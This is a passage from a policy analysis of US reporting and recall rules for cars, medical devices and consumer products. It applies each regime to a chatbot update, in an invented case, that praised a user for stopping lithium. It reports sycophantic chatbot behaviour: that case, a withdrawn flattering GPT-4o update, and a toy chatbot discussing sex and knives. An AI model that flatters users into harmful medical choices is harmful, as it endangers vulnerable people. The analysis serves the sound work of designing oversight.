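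The Transportation Department's inspector general found in June 2015 that GM had sent NHTSA early warning data on the cars it later recalled, including more than 15,000 field reports and about 2,000 death and injury reports. Carmakers sorted such reports into 24 broad categories, although a car has about 15,000 parts, and NHTSA did not check whether they sorted them consistently. NHTSA staff also had a state trooper's report that linked the switch to airbags failing in a fatal crash, but they missed the connection. They had considered opening an investigation in 2007 and decided against it.

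Some carmakers did not send all the data. Honda left out 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014, and paid $70 million in penalties in 2015. The inspector general reported in 2023 that NHTSA was still missing its own targets for finishing defect investigations. So a chatbot regulator that collects counts will also need people to read them and a way to check them against other sources.

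### Reporting crashes of automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and if one of these things happened:

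- someone died or went to hospital
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car
- a self-driving car was involved and any vehicle needed towing.

Reports of self-driving cars' less serious crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

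"Notice" means information from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it or concluded that there is a defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends this definition on the ground that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay them. NHTSA publishes the data every month. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The maximum penalty is now $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

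The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order reduced companies' work by dropping the one-day report once required for the most serious crashes and most duplicate reports of the same crash. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses, which would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect total mileage, because it uses the order to find crashes worth investigating, not to compare companies. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file a total of about 9,600 reports a year, with each report taking roughly two hours.

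A short deadline does not guarantee a complete report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of both its one-day report to NHTSA and its follow-up report. In meetings with officials, staff played a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video.

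California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars that November. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Cruise had met the deadline. A form asking only for a short statement about the crash would not have caught the omission, but a form could have asked what the car did after the impact. Officials found out because two agencies shared information and there was a recording to check.

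### When the repair is an update

Recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, are the closest precedent for handling a chatbot defect, because the fault is in how software behaves, and the company owns every vehicle and can update them all remotely. Each recall is a formal admission of the defect and a public record of it, but the cars usually stay on the road.

| Behaviour | Vehicles | Earliest event reported | Fix in every vehicle | Decision to recall |
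|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

In the first two cases, Waymo fixed the fault before it decided on a recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that it had replaced more than four months earlier, during an NHTSA investigation. Waymo states in the report that it held the recall to meet reporting obligations. So under car law, fixing a fault quietly does not remove the duty to report it.

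According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus fault began with an August 2025 update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, an older feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses sometimes made them drive on while a school bus still had its stop arm out. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating why this was happening more often. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out an urgent fix and began to analyse how much risk the behaviour posed. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall 33 days later, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the five working days for reporting started only then.

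Waymo's recalls also show that a behaviour may persist after the company declares it fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents under review had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The construction-zone fix also failed to stop the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The company updated its software on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, although it did not yet have a final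 remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A company can therefore report a defect first, restrict what the product does, and finish the repair later. NHTSA allowed the same in an earlier recall over flooded roads, but told Waymo to amend its report once it had a final remedy.

None of the three recalls in the table required a letter to owners, because Waymo owned all the cars. Carmakers that sell to the public must still write to owners, even if they fix the defect with an over-the-air software update. Tesla, for example, had to notify the owners of about two million cars when it updated its Autopilot software in December 2023.

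### Applying this to a chatbot

The most useful rule to borrow is the duty to report a defect even if it hasn't hurt anyone. In the invented lithium case, engineers reproduced the fault on 8 April. If that counted as determining that the update was dangerous, a rule like Part 573 would have required a report about a week later, even if nobody had been to hospital. A rule like the crash order would have applied from 25 March, when the sister complained, and required a report by 30 March. A drafter could use both triggers, since a company can delay deciding that an update is dangerous but has less control over when complaints arrive. The crash order's trigger depends on a physical impact, though, so a chatbot rule would need a different test for which complaints require a report.

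A chatbot company owns its software as Waymo owns its cars, so a rule that required letters to owners would only make the company notify itself. The rule should require it to notify the users who received the bad advice. The completion rate, or the share of recalled products fixed, is also the wrong measure of success, since a rollback, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, reaches every user. The company should report how many exposed users it has notified.

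Identifying the defect is harder with a chatbot. GM's critics proved their point by comparing two switches, but the faulty chatbot update has no such part to examine, only a higher rate of bad answers. A legal duty could still apply, since the 1975 wheel case allows the government to prove a defect from failures alone, and Waymo recalled its software after noticing that a behaviour was becoming more frequent. But chatbot failures are harder to recognise than broken wheels, because someone has to judge whether each reply encouraged a user to stop a medication or merely sympathised.

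The rate also needs a baseline. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. A chatbot that gives medical advice could be compared with its previous version, a competitor's chatbot or a doctor. The previous version is the easiest to test if the company has kept it, but that comparison wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had always been bad. The wheel case's comparison with similar parts suggests including competitors' chatbots as well.

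Small changes take many test conversations to detect. In the earlier example, where bad replies rose from 2 to 90 in 1,000, about a hundred test conversations with each version would usually reveal the difference. If the rate had only doubled, from 2 to 4 in 1,000, it would take about 12,000 with each. The smaller change could still hurt many people across hundreds of millions of users, so a duty that covers only what a company notices would give companies a reason to run small tests. An update may also improve some answers and worsen others, so rolling it back would bring back the old faults, a problem that rarely arises when a carmaker replaces a switch.

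A chatbot company should therefore have to report the rate before the update, after it and after the fix, with the number of conversations behind each figure. Someone outside the company also needs a way to check these figures. The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles as of November 2025, as Topka (2025) told the company on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. No third party sees a chatbot give medical advice, so a regulator would need access to the logs or to both versions of the model.

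## How medical device makers report injuries

A carmaker's main duty is to report defects, but a medical device maker must also report individual deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), often before anyone knows whether the device was to blame. Reporting before the cause is known suits chatbots, because nobody can prove that the man in the invented example would have kept taking his lithium if the chatbot had not congratulated him on stopping.

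### Reporting without proof of cause

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), usually called Part 803, requires a manufacturer to report when information reasonably suggests that one of its devices "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. A device can contribute through its design, its labelling or a user's mistake, so a manufacturer must still report if the patient misused the product. If the chatbot in the published case of manic psychosis had been a medical device, the clinicians' judgment of its role would have met this part of the test.

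An injury to a patient is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment or damage. Hospital admission alone does not qualify. A manic episode that ended after a month in a ward would count if doctors thought the patient's life was in danger. Otherwise, the manufacturer could argue that the episode was not a serious injury because the patient recovered fully. Drafters who want a chatbot disclosure rule to cover psychiatric harm should therefore include it explicitly in the definition.

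Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to perform as intended. The rule covers many near misses, which the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU mostly leave out.

A report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may expressly deny it. A company can therefore report a suspicion without first deciding whether to accept blame. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour, because the FDA can still act on what it learns and an injured patient can still sue.

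A manufacturer does not have to report an injury if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to it. The manufacturer must keep the information behind that conclusion for at least two years, and FDA staff can inspect and copy it. A similar rule for chatbots would leave a record of each complaint that a company dismissed.

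### Deadlines for manufacturers and hospitals

| Who reports | What they report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | a reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
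| Hospital | death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | serious injury | manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The 30 days start when any employee of the manufacturer has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A complaint to the help desk is enough, and the company cannot wait for its engineers to investigate. The five days start later, when a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone who handles such reports, learns that the event calls for urgent action. They may learn this from a single case or an analysis of trends.

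These rules do not make clear when a chatbot company would become aware of an injury. Suppose a user types, "I stopped my pills like you said and now I'm in hospital." The company's computers have the message, but perhaps no employee will read it. Part 803 defines becoming aware as something an employee does. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* counts the deadline from when a manufacturer receives "or otherwise" becomes aware of information from any source. A regulator could argue that the company received the message when the user sent it. The company could answer that it receives millions of messages a day. A chatbot rule should settle this, perhaps by requiring companies to search for such messages and counting the deadline from when the search finds one.

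Hospitals have a separate duty to report because Congress did not trust manufacturers to hear about every failure. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office estimated that the FDA received reports of fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to report. The duty also covers nursing homes and outpatient clinics, and psychiatric facilities count as hospitals. These institutions do not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, and doctors' private offices are exempt. A psychiatrist in private practice who learned from a patient about a chatbot's advice could report it but would not have to.

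### Corrections and recalls

Fixing a problem does not exempt a device maker from reporting it. Part 806 of the FDA's regulations covers corrections and removals. A correction is a change to a device that leaves it where people use it, so rolling back a therapy chatbot would be one. If the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports and Records* requires the manufacturer to report the correction within ten working days of starting it. The manufacturer need not report it again if it has already done so under Part 803.

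"Risk to health" is broader than "serious injury" because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals*, it includes temporary or medically reversible harm. A manic episode that ended in full recovery might not be reportable as an injury under Part 803, but the rollback that followed it would still be reportable under Part 806. A company could try to avoid reporting the rollback by describing it as an improvement in tone, since changes that improve a device's quality without reducing a risk to health are exempt. It would still have to keep a record of the change, which would help an inspector who doubted the description.

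Many of these corrections are also recalls. Part 7 of the regulations sets out how the FDA sorts recalls by danger:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

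An update that encouraged people with bipolar disorder to stop lithium could well warrant a Class I recall. Manufacturers usually recall products voluntarily, and the FDA assigns the class. The recall plan also sets how far the warning must go, whether to wholesalers, to hospitals and shops, or to the people using the product. A chatbot rule could similarly specify when a company must write to every exposed user and when notifying the regulator is enough.

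In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with its recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures do not predict how often a therapy chatbot would need a recall, because most of the devices analyse medical images or signals, and a scanner that contains AI may be recalled for a fault unrelated to the AI. They do suggest that reporting matters most soon after release, a period that starts again each time a chatbot is changed, which can be every few weeks.

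### Late, missing and hidden reports

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) uses this database to measure how often manufacturers meet the 30-day limit. The study covers 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compares the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

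| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts more than 1.2 million late reports, including those without usable dates. The study it describes shows that about 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were late, and some of the undated ones probably were too. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. More than half of the late reports came from three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the sample and involved 13 devices, so most companies seem able to report on time. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk devices and 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones.

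Manufacturers supplied the starting dates themselves, so a company that misstated when it learned of an injury would appear to have reported on time. The study also could not establish why reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. Delays can matter a great deal, though. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Everhart and colleagues recommended that the FDA send warning letters and follow them with enforcement.

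Unreported events are harder to count. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, the results varied widely, and respondents relied on memory. Still, the figures suggest that many health workers who see such an event never report one.

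Underreporting may be worse for software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of the 5.1 million device reports in MAUDE between 2015 and 2019 were for products that are themselves software. The count leaves out software built into machines, and it may be low because few standalone software products were in use or because they were safe. But software failures are also harder to notice, because bad advice from software, including a chatbot, looks the same as good advice, whereas a broken infusion pump sets off an alarm.

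MAUDE cannot show how dangerous a device is because it contains unverified and duplicate reports and no count of the devices in use. A hundred reports about one pump might mean that it is unsafe, that it is widely used or that its maker reports problems conscientiously. In an editorial linked to the BMJ study, researchers argued that the FDA should also search routine health records for harm, without waiting for reports. For chatbots, that would require doctors to record whether a patient had used one, but they rarely ask.

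For two decades, the FDA also kept many reports out of MAUDE. Part 803 allows the agency to exempt manufacturers from the normal rules, and its alternative summary reporting programme let the makers of certain devices send periodic summaries of familiar problems, which the public could not search. Kaiser Health News disclosed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into these hidden files since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden files contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions, so a surgeon checking MAUDE would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were.

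The FDA's mistake was to hide the summary counts from the public. It ended the programme in 2019 and released data on 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. Manufacturers can still summarise many malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries now appear in the public MAUDE database, and deaths and serious injuries need individual reports. This division would suit chatbots. They have more than a billion users, so requiring a separate report on every reply that might have hurt someone would overwhelm the regulator. Companies could instead count the harmless cases and report the serious ones individually.

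### When a chatbot is a medical device

These duties apply only if the chatbot is a medical device, which depends on its intended use. Federal law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function in certain ways. It excludes software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) applies the same test to generative AI.

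Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, used three mental health apps to illustrate which apps the FDA regulates as devices. An app that sends motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety falls into a middle group, for which the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules. An app that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician, is a regulated device.

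The FDA can judge a product's intended use from its label, its advertising and the company's statements about it. As under the EU's high-risk rules, the pharmacy chain's chatbot would probably be covered if the chain advertised it as a treatment for depression, but not if the chain offered it only for questions about opening hours. General chatbots such as ChatGPT stay outside device law for similar reasons. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products and software that supports doctors' decisions. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reported that when the guidance came out, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said of products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion".

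ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that month, makes this position harder to defend. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI markets it as neither a diagnostic tool nor a symptom checker. An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that such statements alone cannot determine a product's intended use. The legal argument is persuasive, since a company could otherwise escape regulation with a disclaimer. But only the FDA can enforce the definition, and Makary's remark suggests that the agency had little interest in pursuing general chatbots.

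The FDA has not yet authorised a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, an article on the website of the wellness app Veisund, found no such chatbot for a mental health condition among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026. The agency has been preparing for one, and in November 2025 it asked a committee of outside advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression at home. The chair excluded general chatbots from the discussion. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the advisers hesitated to recommend such a product for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

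According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted prescribers to receive information about patients' use of the chatbot, and makers to collect data on symptoms after release. Either would help connect the conversations that the company sees with the relapses that the clinic sees. At the same meeting, two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require a connection through which outside researchers could test the models, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA had no settled position on disclosure. Guerrieri's slides for the meeting included, among the matters still to consider, who should be notified when a chatbot that updates automatically stops working as intended.

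In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which Arnold & Porter summarises in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards, for example by repeating safety tests, having clinicians review samples of its output and checking for a decline in performance. It also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, which makes it hard to judge a chatbot by its first few replies.

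The paper is not binding and does not change any reporting duty. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the ideas for monitoring after release may require new legal powers, and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept later monitoring in place of earlier evidence. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The same reply from two products

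Suppose the FDA had cleared a therapy chatbot for adults with bipolar disorder, and the man's psychiatrist had prescribed it. The update, the harmful reply and his hospital admission happen on the same dates as before. In a second version, he gets the same reply from a general-purpose chatbot that its maker has never promoted for medical use.

| What happens | Cleared therapy chatbot | General chatbot |
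|---|---|---|
| 25 March: his sister tells the help desk | report to the FDA due by 24 April | no FDA report |
| Another user tells the help desk that she ignored the same advice | malfunction report due within 30 days | no FDA report |
| 8 April: engineers reproduce the fault, and a manager sees that the company must act urgently | report due about 15 April | no FDA report |
| 9 April: the company restores the earlier version | report due about 23 April, unless an earlier report covered it | no FDA report |
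| Hospital staff learn of the chatbot's reply | they probably have to tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | no duty under Part 803 |

The first row applies even if his illness was not a serious injury, because the manufacturer would still have to report a malfunction if the same reply could contribute to another patient's death. The last row is less certain, since the rules mainly concern devices that a hospital uses on its own patients. In the original example, the company told a regulator on 20 April, which would have met a device maker's 30-day deadline but missed the five-day one.

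The maker of the general chatbot does not have to report the case to the FDA, though it might have to report it in the EU, and some US states have separate rules on chatbots and suicide risk. The therapy company might have avoided the fault, because the maker of a cleared device needs the FDA's permission for many significant changes. It can get permission in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. An update to make the chatbot warmer would have had to fit the plan or go through a new review.

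If the therapy company had built its product on another company's model, it would still be responsible for reporting injuries. The model's developer would usually have no such duty, because a general-purpose model is not a medical device. The developer could change the model without knowing that a therapy product depended on the old behaviour, and the therapy company might first hear of the change from the man's sister. The FDA asked in August how manufacturers should detect such changes. It also proposed a voluntary file through which developers could give the agency confidential details of their models. A stronger rule would require developers to notify companies before changing a model they use, and to keep the old version available while those companies investigate a complaint.

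Device law, like the EU's high-risk rules, rewards companies for avoiding medical claims. A competitor that makes no such claims has none of the duties in the middle column of the table, even if its chatbot gives the same advice as the therapy product. Basing chatbot duties on what the product does, or on how many people use it for medical questions, would remove that advantage.

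## How makers of consumer products report hazards

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates treadmills, toys, heaters and thousands of other household goods. Companies that sell these goods must report a hazard within 24 hours, while carmakers have five working days and makers of medical devices usually have 30 days. The CPSC reporting law probably does not cover a chatbot on a website or a phone. It is still useful to anyone drafting disclosure rules for chatbots, because it limits how long a company can delay a report while it investigates, and because it comes with a secrecy rule that consumer groups want Congress to repeal.

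### One day to report, ten to investigate

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Under the U.S. Code, they must "immediately" inform the agency if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product:

- breaks a safety rule or ban, or a voluntary standard on which the agency has relied
- contains a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public
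- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A company may have to report a hazard even if nobody has been hurt. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) notes that this duty applies even if the company does not know what is wrong with the product. The regulations give the example of a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide builds up but does not. The fan is defective even if the cause of the failure is unknown.

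CPSC (2019) interprets the requirement to report "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency assumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have uncovered. It also allows up to five working days for information to get from an employee who can understand its significance to the person responsible for reporting.

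In the invented lithium case, the ten working days would have started with the sister's complaint on 25 March and ended on 8 April, the day engineers reproduced the fault. The report would have been due between 9 and 16 April, depending on how quickly the information reached the right person. The company told a regulator on 20 April, so it would have missed even the latest due date.

The agency also treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. A similar rule for chatbots would weaken a company's excuse that no employee had read a message from a user in hospital, at least if the company could easily have searched for such messages.

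The definition of a serious injury is also broader than the one for medical devices. It includes any injury that requires hospital treatment or more than a day off work, so the man's admission would probably count even if he recovered fully.

Whether the update would count as a defect is less clear. Under the regulations, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, because the knife would be useless without it. A chatbot company could argue that warmth makes its product pleasant to use. But the agency also considers how obvious a risk is, and the update's risk was less obvious than a blade's because the man could not see that the update had made the chatbot agree with him.

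Everyone in the supply chain has to report unless they actually know that the agency already has adequate information. A retailer can meet the duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending the agency a copy. A chatbot rule could let a pharmacy report the same way through the developer of its model, which would stop each company from assuming that the other had reported. As with medical devices, a company may deny in its report that the product is defective.

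Under the agency's Fast Track programme, a company that reports a problem and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days avoids a preliminary finding by the agency's staff that its product is hazardous. Companies value this because injured customers could use such a finding in court. Twenty working days would be far too long for a chatbot rollback, so a similar incentive should depend on how soon the company notifies the affected users.

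### What the agency may publish

Reports under section 15(b) are usually confidential. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, the agency may publish the information only if the company consents, or if the agency has filed a complaint alleging a substantial hazard, agreed on a remedy with the company, or published a finding about public health or safety.

This restriction comes from section 6(b) of the act, which also slows the release of other information that identifies a manufacturer. The agency must send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before publication, unless it publishes a finding that public health and safety require less notice. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. When CPSC proposed changes to its disclosure rules, it explained that the notice period was 30 days until 2008 and that the Supreme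 Court ruled in 1980 that the restrictions apply even to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

There is a reasonable case for section 6(b). A government warning can destroy a product's sales, and a correction may not restore them. Companies also have to report before they are sure anything is wrong, and they would be more reluctant to do so if every report became public the next day. According to the law firm Mintz (2020), the agency can still publish over a company's objection after at least five more days' notice, and manufacturers very rarely sue to stop it.

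Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* describes section 6(b) as an "effective veto" for manufacturers and blames it for avoidable injuries and deaths. "Veto" overstates the companies' legal power, but a small agency may well prefer to negotiate the wording rather than defend a lawsuit. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) supported the CPSC's proposed changes but said they would not remove the underlying restrictions.

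Even 15 days is a long time to delay a warning about a chatbot. The man in the example entered hospital three weeks after the update, so a 15-day wait for the chatbot's maker to comment would have taken up most of the time in which a warning could have helped him. A drafter could keep unproven reports confidential and still require the company to tell exposed users at once.

Congress partly worked around section 6(b) in 2008 by ordering the agency to create a public complaints database, SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011. Consumers, doctors, officials and others can report an injury or a risk of one. The agency normally forwards a complete report to the manufacturer within five working days and publishes it ten working days later, without the reporter's name. The manufacturer can add a comment or argue that the report is materially inaccurate. The agency does not guarantee that the reports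 are accurate, and in 2012 a federal judge barred it from publishing one that he found misleading.

A similar site for chatbots would let the man's sister report what happened without going through the company's help desk. She could attach the conversation, which is better evidence than most complaints about toasters include. But she would first need a way to remove his medical details, and the site would also receive many complaints about replies that were merely annoying.

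### Peloton and Gree

The Peloton Tread+ case shows how a company can learn of a hazard gradually and keep selling the product. *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the settlement that ended the case, gives CPSC's account. Peloton sold about 125,000 of the treadmills between September 2018 and April 2021. From December 2018, it received reports that the back of the treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath. It began moving a warning label to the back and considered adding a guard, but did not report the hazard.

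On 3 March 2021, Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died under a Tread+ treadmill. It reported to the agency the next day, more than two years after the first incidents. By then it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects pulled under the machine, including 13 injuries. Peloton left contact details for some consumers out of its report, so the agency had to issue a subpoena to get them.

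The agency warned the public on 17 April, before Peloton agreed to a recall. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but on 5 May it recalled the treadmill, offered refunds and apologised for resisting. Both sides in the argument over section 6(b) could cite this episode, since the agency warned people against the company's wishes, but only six weeks after receiving the report.

Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million without admitting the charges. Of this, $3.04 million was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, and $16.025 million was for reporting late. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC’s Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) notes that the second amount was the largest penalty the law then allowed for late reporting. It equalled the price of about 3,700 Tread+ treadmills at $4,295 each.

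The dehumidifier maker Gree also faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said two executives of its American company, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, received several reports in September 2012 that the machines could catch fire, and that the company kept selling them for at least six more months before telling the agency. CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers* links the machines to more than 450 fires. Gree companies paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million to settle the criminal case against them.

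A jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of conspiracy to defraud the agency and failure to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to MyNewsLA. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* calls the case the first of its kind, more than fifty years after Congress passed the act. An executive deciding whether to delay a report would have good reason to fear prison, even though prosecution has been rare enough to make it seem unlikely.

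CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum civil penalties that have applied since January 2022, at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The agency's next inflation adjustment was due by 1 December 2026, for violations from January 2027. Penalties close to the maximum are fairly common. Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five above $15 million for late reporting since 2023.

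The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that large companies treat such sums as a cost of doing business. It quotes Peter Feldman, now the agency's acting chairman, who worried in 2021 that the limits were too low for large online marketplaces. *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announces a bill that would raise the limits. The limit for a related series of violations would matter most for chatbots, since one faulty update can produce millions of bad replies that a court might count as a single series.

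Higher penalties would achieve little without investigators. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts.

### Recalls that consumers ignore

Most product recalls are voluntary. The company and the agency agree on a nonbinding plan to repair or replace the product or refund its price. If they cannot agree, the agency can order these remedies, but only after offering a hearing.

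Few consumers respond to recalls. At a workshop in 2017, the agency presented figures showing that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The second figure is probably too low, because people who throw away a cheap recalled toy rarely tell its maker. But the difference is large, mainly because the maker of a toaster seldom knows who bought it. Companies get a much better response when they can write to each buyer.

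A chatbot company can notify affected users more easily than a maker of consumer products can, because it has an account and often an email address for most of them. But people also ignore emails, and those who used the chatbot without logging in may be impossible to reach. A rule could also require the company to show a notice inside the chatbot and count how many people open it, because almost any campaign would look successful if judged by the number of emails sent.

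Like a carmaker's letter to owners, a mandatory recall notice must normally describe the hazard and the remedy. It must also give the number and type of known injuries and the ages of the people hurt. A chatbot rule could require these injury details too.

### Whether US law treats a chatbot as a product

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article" produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The word suggests a physical object, and the agency has concentrated on software that makes a physical product dangerous, such as an app that can switch on a heater by accident. It has not established that a chatbot supplied on its own is an article. So the pharmacy and its developer probably have no duty to report under section 15(b), even if the chatbot harms many customers.

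A toy with a chatbot inside is a consumer product. In November 2025, FoloToy suspended sales of a talking teddy bear after researchers at a consumer group found that it would discuss sex and explain where to find knives. If a toy like this encouraged a child to do something dangerous, its manufacturer would struggle to argue that section 15(b) did not apply. The developer of the model might still argue that a program on a remote server is not part of the toy.

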